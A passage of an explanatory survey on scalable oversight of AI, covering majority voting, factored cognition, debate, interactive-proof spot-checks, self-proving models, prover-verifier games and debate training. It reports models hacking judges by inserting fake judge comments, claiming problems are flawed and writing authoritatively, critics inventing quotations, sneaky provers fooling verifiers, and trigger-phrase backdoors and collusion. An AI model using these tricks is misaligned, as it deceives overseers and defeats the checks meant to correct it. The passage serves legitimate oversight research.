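Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, took this much further. Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one at a time, and never puts a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs it takes 1,048,575 moves. Each call to the model, GPT-4.1 mini, received the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned one move and the new position. The system kept asking until one answer was ahead of every other by k votes. If the model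 is right with probability p at each of s steps, and there is only one tempting wrong answer, the whole solution is correct with probability

(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)⁻ˢ.

With an error rate of 0.1% per move and no voting (k = 1), the chance of making every move correctly is below 10⁻⁴⁵⁵. Requiring the winning answer to lead by two votes raises the chance to 35%, and requiring a lead of three raises it to 99.9%. Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three, and the system made all the moves without a mistake.

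The formula assumes that the copies make their mistakes in different places. In a trial on 10,000 of the steps, two runs of the model never failed on the same step. In the full run, a few steps were much harder than the rest for no apparent reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting. The system threw away answers that were very long or badly formatted, because these were often signs of confusion that several copies shared.

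Voting lowers accuracy on a question that most copies get wrong. Suppose copies give the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer the other 60%. If an answer needs a lead of three votes to win, the right answer wins only 23% of the time, and if it needs a lead of ten, it wins only 2% of the time. If one leaf in 10,000 has this problem, a tree with 1,000 leaves can't be fully correct more than about 90% of the time, however many copies vote.

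An untrusted AI may have such questions by design. If a model lies whenever it sees a certain phrase, every copy tells the same lie, and the vote is unanimous. Meyerson and colleagues argue that giving each agent one tiny task makes it harder for agents to collude. That seems right for collusion that depends on passing information from step to step, but copies that share a habit can all give the same false answer without communicating.

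The puzzle also suited the method unusually well, because every move had exactly one right answer and the researchers supplied the strategy. They distinguish carrying out a plan from having the insight to make one, and their main result concerns only carrying out a plan. In early experiments, they had models split large multiplication problems themselves and vote on the splits, and they call the results promising.

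### Trials with human judges and with novels

The best-known experiments on splitting up judgment come from the research organisation Ought, which in 2020 was studying factored cognition, the idea that a group can do complex intellectual work even if each member sees only a small part of it. In the experiment Ought (2020) reported, an expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert backed the claim with sub-claims and short quotations, and a second expert added quotations against it. Each judge then saw only one step of the argument, without the review, and estimated how likely that step was to hold. Ought accepted a claim only if every step passed.

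Of the 49 claims that Ought analysed, 24 were true. Based on the judges' estimates, Ought accepted ten of the true claims and one of the 25 false ones, so 69% of its verdicts were correct. That figure overstates the method's accuracy, because Ought chose the pass mark for accepting a claim after seeing the results, and another reasonable choice gave 55%. Judges who saw only the claim also reached 55% when Ought fitted the pass mark to their answers.

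Most of the true claims failed, as one would expect if a single rejected step is enough to fail an argument. The arguments averaged 4.2 steps, and if judges wrongly reject a sound step 19% of the time, only about 41% of sound arguments of that length survive. With a different pass mark, nine false claims got through, and Ought found that judges had overlooked missing evidence in eight of them. One false claim was that a film is about high-school activists. The supporting quotations called them "kids" and "brats". Elsewhere the review made clear that they were older and that one had finished college, but no short quotation could show this. A judge who sees only one step can't tell what the rest of the text would add.

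Ought hoped that larger trees and better instructions would help. A reader of *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* later looked for further results, found none, and called the results in the update inconclusive.

*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) applied the idea to novels. A program cut each book into sections. A version of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, summarised the sections, then summarised groups of those summaries, and continued until one summary covered the whole book. People trained the model by writing and comparing summaries at each level. They judged each summary only against the section or summaries it was based on, so they didn't have to read the book.

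For the test, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rated the summaries from 1 to 7. More than 5% of the best model's summaries scored a 6 and more than 15% scored a 5, but on average the model's summaries were much worse than those written by people. Summaries of whole books also scored lower than the model's work on any single step, because mistakes built up from level to level. Further training on the higher levels didn't help.

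The model misread a passage of *Pride and Prejudice* in which a man asks for the heroine's hand. The chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the model saw only the passage and wrote that he had asked for her hand in marriage. A person checking the next level up would see a proposal in the lower-level summary and approve a summary that mentions one. Wu and colleagues also worry that summaries could miss themes such as a slowly growing resentment, because each sign is too small to appear in any chapter's summary. The tree of summaries does make some errors easier to correct, since a reader who doubts the proposal can trace it to the original passage.

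GPT-3 could take in only about 1,500 words at a time. Current models can read a whole novel at once and would probably get the dance right. But oversight depends on how much the person can take in, and that hasn't changed.

### Who chooses the split

People designed the splits in all these experiments except the multiplication trials. A survey, *Test-time Scaling of LLMs* (2025), finds that fixed splits like these suit tasks with a well-known process, such as the stages of a software project. The splits are predictable, and their designers can add checks for mistakes that models are known to make. But they can't adapt to individual cases, and the survey suggests that models could help with that.

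Letting an untrusted model choose the sub-questions is risky because it can choose ones that it can't reliably answer. Obfuscated arguments therefore affect amplification as well as debate. Nobody can tell such a split from a good one without working through the whole tree of sub-questions.

*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) suggests splitting tasks and using AI-written critiques to supervise AI systems that help very large groups of citizens deliberate, where no person could read everything the participants wrote.

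### Can insight be split?

Some problems seem to need one mind to consider the whole problem at once. For example, the sum-check protocol depends on turning a logical formula into a polynomial, and it's hard to see how a group would reach that idea if each member had an hour and one small question about the formula. Even if such problems are rare, one part that nobody can split or answer can spoil the result when every part of a task has to be right.

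Christiano and colleagues reply that the split doesn't have to be efficient. If ten copies of a model working together do even 10% better than one copy, the model can learn from the result, and the next round can build on it. The copies can also work one after another, each continuing from the last one's notes, much as a mathematician returns to a problem every morning. Christiano and colleagues add that companies and other organisations often outperform individuals, even though their members have conflicting interests and copies of a model would not.

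This reply shows that many tasks that look indivisible can be split among people, but not that all of them can. A mathematician who returns to a problem remembers hunches that never made it into the notes. Employees also share years of experience, whereas Ought's judges had only a few lines of text.

A more promising answer is to separate finding an idea from checking it, so that an AI could supply the insight and people could check it in parts. A comment below *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* describes two versions of the assumption behind these methods. In the strong version, a person can either answer any question directly or find a way to split it and combine the answers. In the weak version, there is a tree of subquestions in which a person could verify every step, but the person may be unable to find it. Amplification needs the strong version, while debate needs only the weak one,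 provided that the debaters can find the tree. In the sum-check, for example, each step is easy to follow once someone has thought of the polynomial.

### One branch or the whole tree

In the tree with 1,000 leaves, the judge in a debate sees only one leaf, while amplification's answer depends on all 1,000. If one leaf is wrong and Bob knows which, the judge will see it. In amplification, the error passes up the tree, and the person at the top sees only ten answers, one of which rests on a mistake two levels below it.

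Amplification has a different advantage. Christiano and colleagues point out that a separate copy of the model answers each sub-question and is trained to answer it well. A debater answers sub-questions too, but its training rewards it for defending its answer to the main question, so both debaters have a reason to mislead the judge.

*Debate Minus Factored Cognition* offers an argument for debate that doesn't require a tree. It assumes that whenever a proposal is bad, some explanation would show a person why, and that whenever an objection is misleading, some explanation would show what is wrong with it. The post defends both assumptions by asking what it could mean for an outcome to violate people's values if no explanation could ever make them see it. The assumptions are plausible for an alarm message. If someone points out that "line blocked" could refer to either of two tubes, a nurse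 will see the problem without splitting the task into parts.

The post proposes different rules to go with this argument. After each turn, the person judges only the latest statement. A debater gains one point for an objection that seems decisive, loses two when the opponent's next objection seems decisive, and can concede at any time. Suppose the debate has a 10% chance of ending after each turn. A debater who makes a misleading objection gains one point, but if the debate continues, an honest opponent exposes it and the debater loses two. On average the debater loses 0.8 points and would do better to concede. With a penalty of only one point, the debater would gain 0.1 on average.

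The method is weaker in theory because the judge assesses each statement on its merits and never assumes that a debater could back up a huge computation. The argument therefore supports debate only for problems in NP, rather than PSPACE. The scheme also fails if a liar can always find another convincing reply, since the judge then can't tell honest from dishonest play. The author conceded this in a later edit. Even if honesty is the winning strategy, honest debaters concede almost immediately and get little practice at exposing lies.

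## Checking one AI system without an opponent

Debate needs a second AI that is as capable as the first and has a reason to tell the truth. Chen and colleagues doubt these conditions are realistic, so they ask whether an overseer could question a single AI instead, even about a task that depends on human judgment.

### Why one AI is not enough in general

In the odd-or-even problem, a verifier who asks only a few of the questions can't rely on a single prover. The reasoning behind this leaves open the possibility that a real AI would lack the computing power to lie successfully, since its messages would have to be as convincing as an honest prover's. Much of cryptography relies on such limits on attackers, and cryptographers call a protocol that is sound only against limited provers an "argument". *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024) proves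 that the limits don't help when the oracle is random ("ROM" stands for "random oracle model"). For some tasks that consult the oracle t times, the number of questions the verifier has to ask grows in proportion to t, however long it talks to the prover.

Their cheating prover runs the honest prover's program and gives it the oracle's true answers, except for one, which it reverses. The program then argues as usual for a conclusion that would be right if the reversed answer were true. If the task depends on 100,000 judgments, a verifier who asks for 1,000 of them misses the reversed one about 99% of the time. Cheating this way takes little more computation than being honest, so any AI that can play the honest prover can also cheat.

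The proof works only if the conclusion depends on single answers and the oracle's answers have no pattern. Chen and colleagues found a way around the result for each condition.

### When a few wrong judgments don't matter

A computation is ε-robust if its output stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change, no matter which ones. This must hold even if changing an early answer changes which questions are asked later.

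Suppose the engineers want to know whether nurses find the pump's new alarm messages clearer than the old ones. An AI combines 100,000 judgments about pairs of messages in different situations and reports that the new ones are clearer. Suppose also that ε is 1%, so that changing any 1,000 of the judgments would not reverse the result.

1. The AI lists all 100,000 questions and answers.
2. It sends the verifier a short fingerprint of the list, computed with a hash tree. It can later reveal any entry and show, with 17 more short values, that the entry was in the list all along. It can't change an entry without changing the fingerprint.
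3. Using a protocol that Kilian published in 1992, it convinces the verifier that it knows a list with this fingerprint, and that the computation gives the reported result when it uses the answers in that list.
4. The verifier picks some entries at random, and the AI reveals them.
5. Nurses answer those questions, and the verifier rejects the result if any of their answers differs from the list.

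Step 3 uses methods that do not relativise, but here they apply only to a finished list, which is ordinary data. The nurses are involved only at step 5, where the questions are about real messages.

If the reported result is false, more than 1,000 entries must be wrong, so each random check has more than a 1% chance of finding one. A hundred checks will find a wrong entry with probability at least 63%, 300 with at least 95%, and 459 with at least 99%. The number of checks needed for a given probability depends only on ε, so it would be the same for a list of ten million entries. It grows in proportion to 1/ε, so with ε at 0.1%, the verifier would need about ten times as many checks.

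The guarantee assumes that the AI can't construct two lists with the same fingerprint. If it could, it could wait to see which entries the verifier picked and then show the list that has the right answers there. Chen and colleagues also give a version that is sound even against an AI with unlimited computing power. In that version, if the questions come in ten stages, each depending on answers from the one before, the bound on the number of human checks is about ten times higher. The verifier's own computing also grows with the length of the list.

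### How robust are real judgments?

Chen and colleagues argue that robustness is a natural requirement because people make mistakes, and a conclusion that a handful of mistakes could overturn doesn't mean much. This argument is convincing for something like a survey. If nurses prefer the new messages in 55% of comparisons, about 5% of the answers would have to change to reverse the majority.

The method is much less convincing for the paper's opening example, a long legal contract in which every passage has to be right. If one of the contract's 1,000 passages is bad, the AI can make the contract look sound by falsifying only one answer in 1,000. The verifier would need about 1,000 random checks for a 63% chance of catching the false answer, so people might as well read the whole contract.

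They suggest making such tasks robust by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer. That protects against careless readers, but not against a lying AI. If five people read each of 1,000 passages, the list has 5,000 answers, and the AI needs to falsify three answers about the same passage. That is 0.06% of the answers, compared with 0.1% if one person read each passage, so the lie is harder to find. The overseer could ask for a weaker conclusion with a margin, such as that at least 95% of the passages are sound, but this would not protect a client whose contract has one ruinous clause among 1,000.

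In a debate, the opponent's job is to find and expose the bad passage. In doubly-efficient debate, if the opponent, Bob, is honest and can find the passage, he needs only one human judgment to expose it.

An honest AI can also be rejected, because it has to predict what the nurses will say and one mismatch is enough to fail. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* points out that each additional check gives a true claim another chance to fail. If the AI's answer matches the nurse's 99.9% of the time, and mismatches are independent, it passes 459 checks only 63% of the time. At 99% it passes 1% of the time. The verifier can fix this by running more checks and tolerating a few mismatches. With 1,000 checks and up to four mismatches allowed, an honest AI that predicts nurses with 99.9% accuracy passes more than 99% of the time, and a dishonest AI whose list is 1% wrong passes about 3%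 of the time. But counting mismatches can't distinguish that dishonest AI from an honest one whose predictions are wrong 1% of the time, and many questions about clarity would divide nurses far more than that.

### Oracles with structure, and oracles that sign

The other case Chen and colleagues solve is an oracle whose answers follow a low-degree polynomial. The AI commits to a polynomial G that encodes all its questions and a polynomial F that encodes all the answers. The verifier picks a random point u, and the AI reveals G(u) and F(u). The verifier then asks the oracle the single question G(u) and checks that the answer is F(u). If even one answer is false, F differs from the polynomial that encodes the true answers, and the two will almost certainly differ at a random point, as in the sum-check protocol. One question is therefore enough, and the conclusion doesn't have to be robust.

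However, G(u) is almost never a real question, so a nurse can't answer it, just as she can't judge a message with x = 5. Chen and colleagues suggest using a database as the oracle, since a standard formula extends its entries to a polynomial. But the polynomial's value at a random point generally depends on every entry, so someone the verifier trusts has to process the whole database. Chen and colleagues describe the protocol as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine learning model could learn. Human judgments may well be learnable in this way, but the protocol needs an exact match, so a model that predicts nurses' judgments correctly 95% of the time isn't enough.

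Chiesa and colleagues describe another solution, which requires neither robustness nor algebra. The oracle attaches a digital signature to each answer, which anyone can check but only the oracle can produce. The AI then proves that it holds signed answers that lead to its conclusion, so the verifier doesn't have to query the oracle. This suits a laboratory that already signs its test results. It wouldn't save the nurses any work, because they would have to answer and sign all 100,000 questions. People also change their minds, so the AI could repeat a question until a nurse signed an answer that supported its conclusion, unless the hospital allowed each question to be asked only once.

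Signatures also help when the data are confidential. A verifier who spot-checks whether a molecule binds to a target learns the molecule's structure, which may be a trade secret. Chiesa and colleagues prove that, for some tasks with a random oracle, no protocol can keep such data hidden, even if the verifier can run for as long as the full computation takes. With signed answers, their protocol can hide the data for every task, assuming secure hash functions exist.

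### Models that learn to prove their answers

In these protocols, the honest prover follows instructions that a theorist wrote, but a language model has to learn how to prove its answers. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) train "self-proving" models, which give an answer and then convince a verifier that it is right. People write the verifier by hand and prove that it is sound.

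They tested this on finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. For 252 and 198, the answer is 18, and the proof is the pair 4 and −5. The verifier checks that 18 divides both numbers and that 4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18. Any common divisor of 252 and 198 also divides the left side of this equation, so it divides 18 and can't be larger than 18. If the model answered 6, no proof could exist, because adding and subtracting multiples of 252 and 198 always gives a multiple of 18, which 6 is not.

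Amit and colleagues used three methods to train a small language model, with 6.3 million parameters, on numbers up to 10,000. In transcript learning, the model imitates examples of successful proofs. In reinforcement learning from verifier feedback, the model generates its own proofs and learns from those the verifier accepts. This works only if the model already succeeds some of the time. Annotated transcript learning adds to the example proofs the first steps of Euclid's algorithm, the calculation that produces the proof.

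| Training | Correct answers | Correct answers with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | none |
| Transcript learning | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Annotated transcript learning | 98.6% | 96.0% |

Reinforcement learning took four million training steps, compared with 100,000 for the other two methods. The table also shows that after plain transcript learning, 38.5% of all answers were correct but unproved, so an overseer who accepted only proved answers would reject them. With annotations, this falls to 2.6%.

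Soundness is a property of the verifier, so it holds for every pair of numbers and every model, including one that knows the verifier's code and has unlimited computing power. The model had to learn to prove its answers, and its 96% success rate is an average over numbers like those it trained on. Given much larger numbers, it may fail to prove anything, but it still can't get a wrong answer accepted. An overseer can therefore measure the model's success rate on a test set without relying on later questions to resemble the test in order to keep wrong answers out.

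The method works only where someone can write a sound verifier. The engineers could write one for the pump's dose limit, since a proof checker is a sound verifier. For the alarm messages, they would need a protocol like the hash-tree protocol and a task robust enough to use it.

### When the verifier learns too

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) also trains a neural network as the verifier. The verifier is rewarded for being right, and the prover for getting the verifier to answer "yes", whether or not that is correct. In one task, the verifier must decide whether a picture contains a blue plus sign. Without being told to use coordinates, the prover learned to send those of the plus, and the verifier learned to look there. When there was no plus, the prover sent the coordinates of the most plus-like patch, and the verifier rejected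 it.

In theory, whether this works depends on when the players commit to their strategies. If the prover commits first, the verifier can exploit anything informative in its messages, so the prover does best by sending nothing useful. If the verifier sees the picture before committing, it can settle on the right answer for that picture without learning how to check anything. The verifier should therefore commit first, before it sees the picture. Anil and colleagues proved that the stable outcomes of this game are then exactly those in which the verifier is sound and a prover can convince it of every true claim. A verifier that the prover could fool would do better by switching to a sound method, because the prover's best response would then be to send real proofs.

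This theorem assumes that the strategies the verifier could learn include a sound method, and that both players find their best strategies. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, found that the theorem also depends on restrictions on the players' strategies. Without these restrictions, the verifier in a stable outcome may be unsound, and a sound verifier may not be part of a stable outcome.

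Anil and colleagues also allow the prover only one message, which limits the game to problems in NP. Hammond and Adam-Day let the verifier ask questions over several rounds, which raises the limit to PSPACE, or to NEXP with a second prover. These limits assume ideal players, which training may not produce. Hammond and Adam-Day are interested in tasks such as checking code against a description that is impractical to turn into a formal specification. They consider training the verifier to reduce its worst error, which is closer to soundness than reducing its average error. But a dishonest prover could later invent an example on which the verifier's error is larger than on any training example.

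### Helpful and sneaky provers

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) played the game with models from the GPT-4 family and school mathematics problems. They had noticed that when a model was trained only to get the right answer, its solutions became increasingly hard to follow. It solved each problem several times over, and its solutions eventually became almost unintelligible, though the answers were still right. People given 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

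In each round of the game, a small verifier first learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. A larger prover then trained in two roles, earning rewards for convincing the verifier with correct solutions when "helpful" and with incorrect solutions when "sneaky". The next round's verifier trained on solutions from both roles.

Over the rounds, the helpful prover became more accurate, and people judged its solutions faster and more reliably. By the end, its solutions were as easy to judge as the original model's, and many more of them were correct. The prover was still less accurate than the model trained only for correct answers, a gap that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. As one way to avoid it, they suggest letting the model reason in any form and then having it write a separate proof for the checker.

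The sneaky prover's mistakes also became subtler: an early solution might contain several obvious blunders, while a later one might have only one wrong equation. People seemed to find the later mistakes harder to catch, but this comes from a pilot study that Kirchner and colleagues say had design flaws.

To measure soundness, Kirchner and colleagues trained new sneaky provers to attack each verifier. When the verifier had a hundredth of the prover's computing power, no attack succeeded within 8,000 training steps after the first round. When it had a thousandth, two of the three kinds of attack kept working until the last of five rounds. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust from round to round, perhaps because a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a model like itself. The researchers did not rule out that better settings would have helped.

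These results are encouraging, but they measure how much effort certain attackers needed and don't prove soundness. Kirchner and colleagues say there is no simple way to test a verifier against every sneaky prover, even within one family of models. An AI that is better at deception than the sneaky provers, or that trains for longer, might find tricks they missed. An unfamiliar trick could make a trained verifier accept a false answer, whereas the risk with a self-proving model on an unfamiliar problem is that it fails to produce a valid proof.

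The training also needed problems with known answers, so that the verifier could learn which solutions were wrong. Mathematical proofs in ordinary language are harder to check, because a proof can reach a true conclusion by a bad argument. Developers could train a grader to match experts' marks, but it might give a bad proof the right mark while pointing to an error that isn't there. A second model could check whether the errors the grader names are real, and the grader could lose reward for those that aren't. That should make the grader's criticisms more useful, but the grader still wouldn't be sound, because the second model also learned from examples and both might miss the same mistake.

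The methods can be ordered by how much of the guarantee someone has proved.

| Method | What is proved | What training has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| One prover with spot-checks | A false result fails, if the task is robust and the fingerprint secure; an honest prover passes | Accurate predictions of human answers |
| Self-proving models | A false answer fails on every input | The ability to write proofs |
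| Prover-verifier games and neural interactive proofs | Ideal players reach a sound verifier in some versions of the game | Both the prover and the verifier |
| Trained graders of ordinary-language proofs | Nothing about the grader's errors | The prover, the grader and any model that checks the grader |

Kirchner and colleagues used the third method in their experiment. Real models don't meet the theorem's conditions, so their evidence for soundness is empirical, as it would be for a grader.

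## Experiments on debate, critics and verifiable rewards

Debate first clearly helped judges in experiments where the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), people argued about short stories, and the judge saw only their arguments and the passages they quoted. Judges picked the right answer 84% of the time, compared with 74% under consultancy, a baseline in which one expert argues for an answer and nobody argues against it. Khan and colleagues (2024) also found a benefit with language models as debaters. But *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Goodman and Shah, 2024) found that when no text was hidden from the judge, debate was not reliably better than letting the judge answer alone.

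Irving and colleagues had proposed using debate to train AI, and this use is harder to test. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported the first training run that made judges more accurate, after earlier attempts had failed. The researchers told each debater which answer to defend, but in the largest experiment so far, from August 2026, the model chose its own answer.

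### One model, three training signals

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed the same throughout and could solve about 67% of the problems on its own. The larger model started slightly below that level and soon passed it. The researchers compared three training signals.

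1. With a judge alone, the model (Alice) writes a solution. The judge votes eight times on whether the final answer is right, and Alice's reward is the share of votes in her favour.
2. With a critic, the same model also plays a second role (Bob) and writes a short critique before the judge votes. Bob's reward is the share of votes against Alice, and training improves the model in both roles.
3. With a verifiable reward, a program compares Alice's final answer with the known answer, and there is no judge.

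Nobody can talk the program into accepting a wrong answer, so the third signal shows roughly how well the other two could do.

| Training signal | Peak accuracy on problems kept out of training | After the peak |
|---|---|---|
| AI judge alone | 72.6% | Declined |
| AI judge with a critic | 74.7% | Stayed near the peak |
| Automatic answer check | 77.3% | Levelled off |

Adding a critic gained 2.1 of the 4.7 points between training with the judge alone and training with the automatic check, or about 45% of the gap. That percentage is uncertain because Kenton and colleagues trained with the automatic check only once. If that run had peaked one point higher, debate would have closed 37% of the gap, and if it had peaked one point lower, 57%. The evidence that debate beats the judge alone is stronger because it comes from four runs with debate and three without. Kenton and colleagues put the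 probability that debate is better at 99.87%, but warn that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

Kenton and colleagues care more about what happened after the peak. They could identify the peak because they knew the correct answers. A company that trains a model to write research plans or legal advice has no correct answers to check against, so it can't tell when to stop training, and every further step with the judge alone may make the model worse.

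These problems had an automatic check that worked better than debate, so nobody needs debate to train a model on them. The researchers used them to measure how well debate works. They warn that on subjective questions, a judge may find it much harder to tell a persuasive argument from a sound one.

### More approval, no more right answers

With the judge alone, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. Kenton and colleagues tracked this with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 when the judge's verdicts always match the truth and 0 when they are no better than chance.

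Suppose Alice answers 100 problems and gets 70 right. Early in training, the judge accepts 65 of the right answers and 10 of the wrong ones, so the correlation between acceptance and correctness is 0.63. Later, Alice still gets 70 right, but the judge accepts 69 of the right answers and 27 of the wrong ones. The judge now accepts 96 answers instead of 75, and the correlation has dropped to 0.20. This is judge hacking, winning a judge's approval by exploiting the judge's errors instead of being right.

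Alice's methods were crude. She declared problems flawed, wrote in an authoritative tone, and inserted fake comments from the judge or Bob. About 90% of her solutions used these methods by the time training was 30% complete, and nearly all did by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

A judge can also be fooled without such tricks. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two much smaller models on school mathematics, using various judges and no critic. In one pairing of model and judge, the judge accepted 57% of the model's answers to new problems before training and 91% afterwards, while the share of right answers fell from 33% to 25%. Many of the wrong answers were fluent solutions with a slip in them. In one that the judge accepted, Randy draws 5 pictures, Peter 8 and Quincy 28, and the model adds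 them up to 31 instead of 41.

When Wang rewarded correct answers directly, the larger of the two models gained about five percentage points. The smaller one still made no detectable gain, so the judge was not always the reason for the lack of progress.

Kenton and colleagues write that judge hacking gets worse when the judge is weaker than the model it judges. Wang found that the amount of hacking was related to how well the judge could initially tell right answers from wrong ones, but saw no clear relation to the gap between the judge and the model. However, Wang tested only 12 pairings of judge and model, too few to settle the matter, and in all but one the judge was at least as large as the model. On either account, a better judge should reduce hacking.

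### The critic has to be kept short

Adding Bob did not make everyone honest. His instructions told him to confirm correct solutions, but he got more reward when the judge voted against Alice. He often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end. He learned to point out steps that Alice had skipped, but also to quibble about wording, such as whether "number" includes complex numbers. When Kenton and colleagues instead told him to make the strongest case against Alice, he ended up behaving the same way.

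In early trials without a length limit, Bob's critiques grew much longer. The judge was biased towards long texts, and Bob won almost every debate. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that Alice's accuracy then collapsed, in a blog post with the same title as the paper, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. The researchers fixed this by penalising critiques longer than 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. All three limits worked, though at 150 words Bob became more aggressive and sometimes dominated the game.

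Kenton and colleagues think that a critic will probably hack the judge unless something restrains it. A word limit is one restraint, but it also stops Bob from explaining subtle errors. In 150 words he can point out a wrong sign, but he could not take a judge through thirty linked questions like those in Barnes and Christiano's physics debates.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton plan to deploy only Alice's first answer and discard everything else, so they accept that Bob may lie as long as his attacks make Alice more accurate. This makes sense if debate is only a training method. It would not suit an overseer who wants to use Bob's objections after training to decide whether to accept a particular answer, because this Bob objects to nearly everything.

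Wells and colleagues ran a similar experiment at about the same time. According to Kenton and colleagues, the model's solutions became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections and judge hacking got worse. Kenton and colleagues note that the problems were easier. The starting model could already solve and judge most of them, and they suspect this is why Wells and colleagues limited how long it could reason. The results conflict less than they seem, since Bob also exploited the judge in Kenton and colleagues' early trials.

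It is not yet clear whether the critic has to learn alongside Alice. The research group Arcadia Alignment studied this without training either. For each of 28 questions, it generated 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution, then worked out what would happen if Alice submitted whichever of several solutions the judge rated highest. On programming problems, giving her more solutions to choose from raised the judge's ratings but lowered her accuracy. Adding a critic reversed the drop in accuracy, and an ordinary critique worked about as well as the most damaging one available.

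Kenton and colleagues, however, found in early trials that critics that did not learn were no better than no critic. A plausible explanation is that a model in training faces the same critic repeatedly and can learn what the critic overlooks. This can't happen when Alice only picks from a list of finished solutions. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that its method can't capture tricks that a model learns on one question and uses on another.

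### Weaker judges and dishonest instructions

A judge that can't solve the problems itself should depend more on what the debaters tell it. To test this, Kenton and colleagues stopped the judge from reasoning before it answered and limited its response to fewer than fifty words. The weakened judge became unreliable fastest when it saw only Alice's solution, more slowly when it also saw Bob's critique, and most slowly when Alice could reply to Bob. Alice's reply made no difference for the normal judge, but it brought the weakened judge's accuracy close to what the normal judge achieved with the critique and no reply.

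In these debates, Bob invented quotations and falsely accused Alice of misreading the problem, often in bold or capitals, and Alice answered in kind. Even so, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics than it did without her reply. The researchers call this a tentative point in favour of longer debates.

In another test, the researchers told Alice to give wrong answers. She did at first, and sometimes revealed the instruction by writing things like "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". But training still rewarded her for convincing the judge, and she eventually ignored the instruction and solved the problems. When the researchers also told Bob to mislead the weakened judge, he kept inventing arithmetic errors until the end of training, but Alice improved about as much as before.

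This is only weak evidence that debate would correct a deceptive AI. Alice had no reason to keep following an instruction that lowered her reward, whereas an AI with aims of its own might behave well during training to keep them. Kenton and colleagues describe the test as relatively mild. Brown-Cohen and Kenton add that if both debaters were already misaligned, they could easily collude to fool the judge. The two researchers plan to begin debate training before a model is misaligned enough to do this.

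### Tricks carry over to new problems more easily than mathematics

A model can do well on its training problems without learning anything that helps on new ones. With the automatic check, Alice's reward was much higher on the training problems than on new ones. The gap was much smaller with a judge, whether or not Bob took part.

This may be a warning sign rather than an advantage of using a judge. Kenton and colleagues repeated the training with a fifth of the problems. With the automatic check, the gap grew a lot, as expected when a model has too few examples to learn from. With the judge alone, it grew only a little. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses are much the same on every problem, while mathematical skills are more specific. For example, writing "the judge is convinced" in a solution can fool the judge as easily in geometry as in algebra. A few problems on which the judge is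 easy to fool might therefore be enough to teach a model a habit that it uses on all problems. The researchers say they don't yet understand the cause of the difference.

They also tried two simpler ways to help the judge, and both did worse than the judge alone. When the judge chose between two solutions, Alice learned to hack it faster, because it often preferred a solution for reasons other than correctness. When Alice had to write short numbered steps for the judge to check one at a time, her accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster. The researchers speculate that the format distracted her from the mathematics.

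Debate may not have closed more of the gap because Bob found it hard to persuade the judge that a solution was wrong, even though he could often tell that it was. In another test, the researchers kept Alice fixed and rewarded Bob for telling right solutions from wrong ones, which he learned to do well. They then rewarded him for getting the judge to reach the right verdict, and he improved only slowly.

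### When a critic helps an untrained judge

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when a critic helps, without training any models. A strong model solves a programming problem or a logic puzzle. A copy of it, acting as critic, says whether it agrees with the solution and why, and the two then exchange rebuttals. A weaker model judges whether the solution is right. In the consultancy baseline, the strong model defends its solution and there is no critic.

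They scored the judge with macro-F1, which averages how well the judge identifies right solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones. The score runs from 0 to 1 and penalises a judge that approves everything. If 60.8% of the solutions are right, such a judge is correct 60.8% of the time but has a macro-F1 of only 0.378.

Debate raised the score by 14 to 16 points out of 100 for three of the five pairs of models and made no significant difference for the other two. For one of the three, the gain fell from 14 points to about 7 when the researchers gave the judge a simpler prompt. Most of the benefit came from rejecting wrong solutions, which matters for training because rewarding wrong solutions teaches the model to produce more of them.

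In the pairs that gained, the critic was better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones than the judge was when it saw only the solution, and the judge checked the critic's claims itself. In the pairs that gained nothing, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less when there was a critic. In the pair from OpenAI's gpt-oss family, the share of correct verdicts that the judge had verified fell from 67–82% without a critic to 16–31% with one. The rest of the time, it mostly summarised what each side had said.

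In June 2026, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal added mathematics problems in *When does debate help a weak judge?* and now counted gains from debate in five of eight combinations of models and tasks. Their table also gives macro-F1 scores for a judge that sees only part of the exchange.

| Task and models (debater / judge) | Solution only | Solution and author's defence | Solution and one critique | Full debate |
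|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
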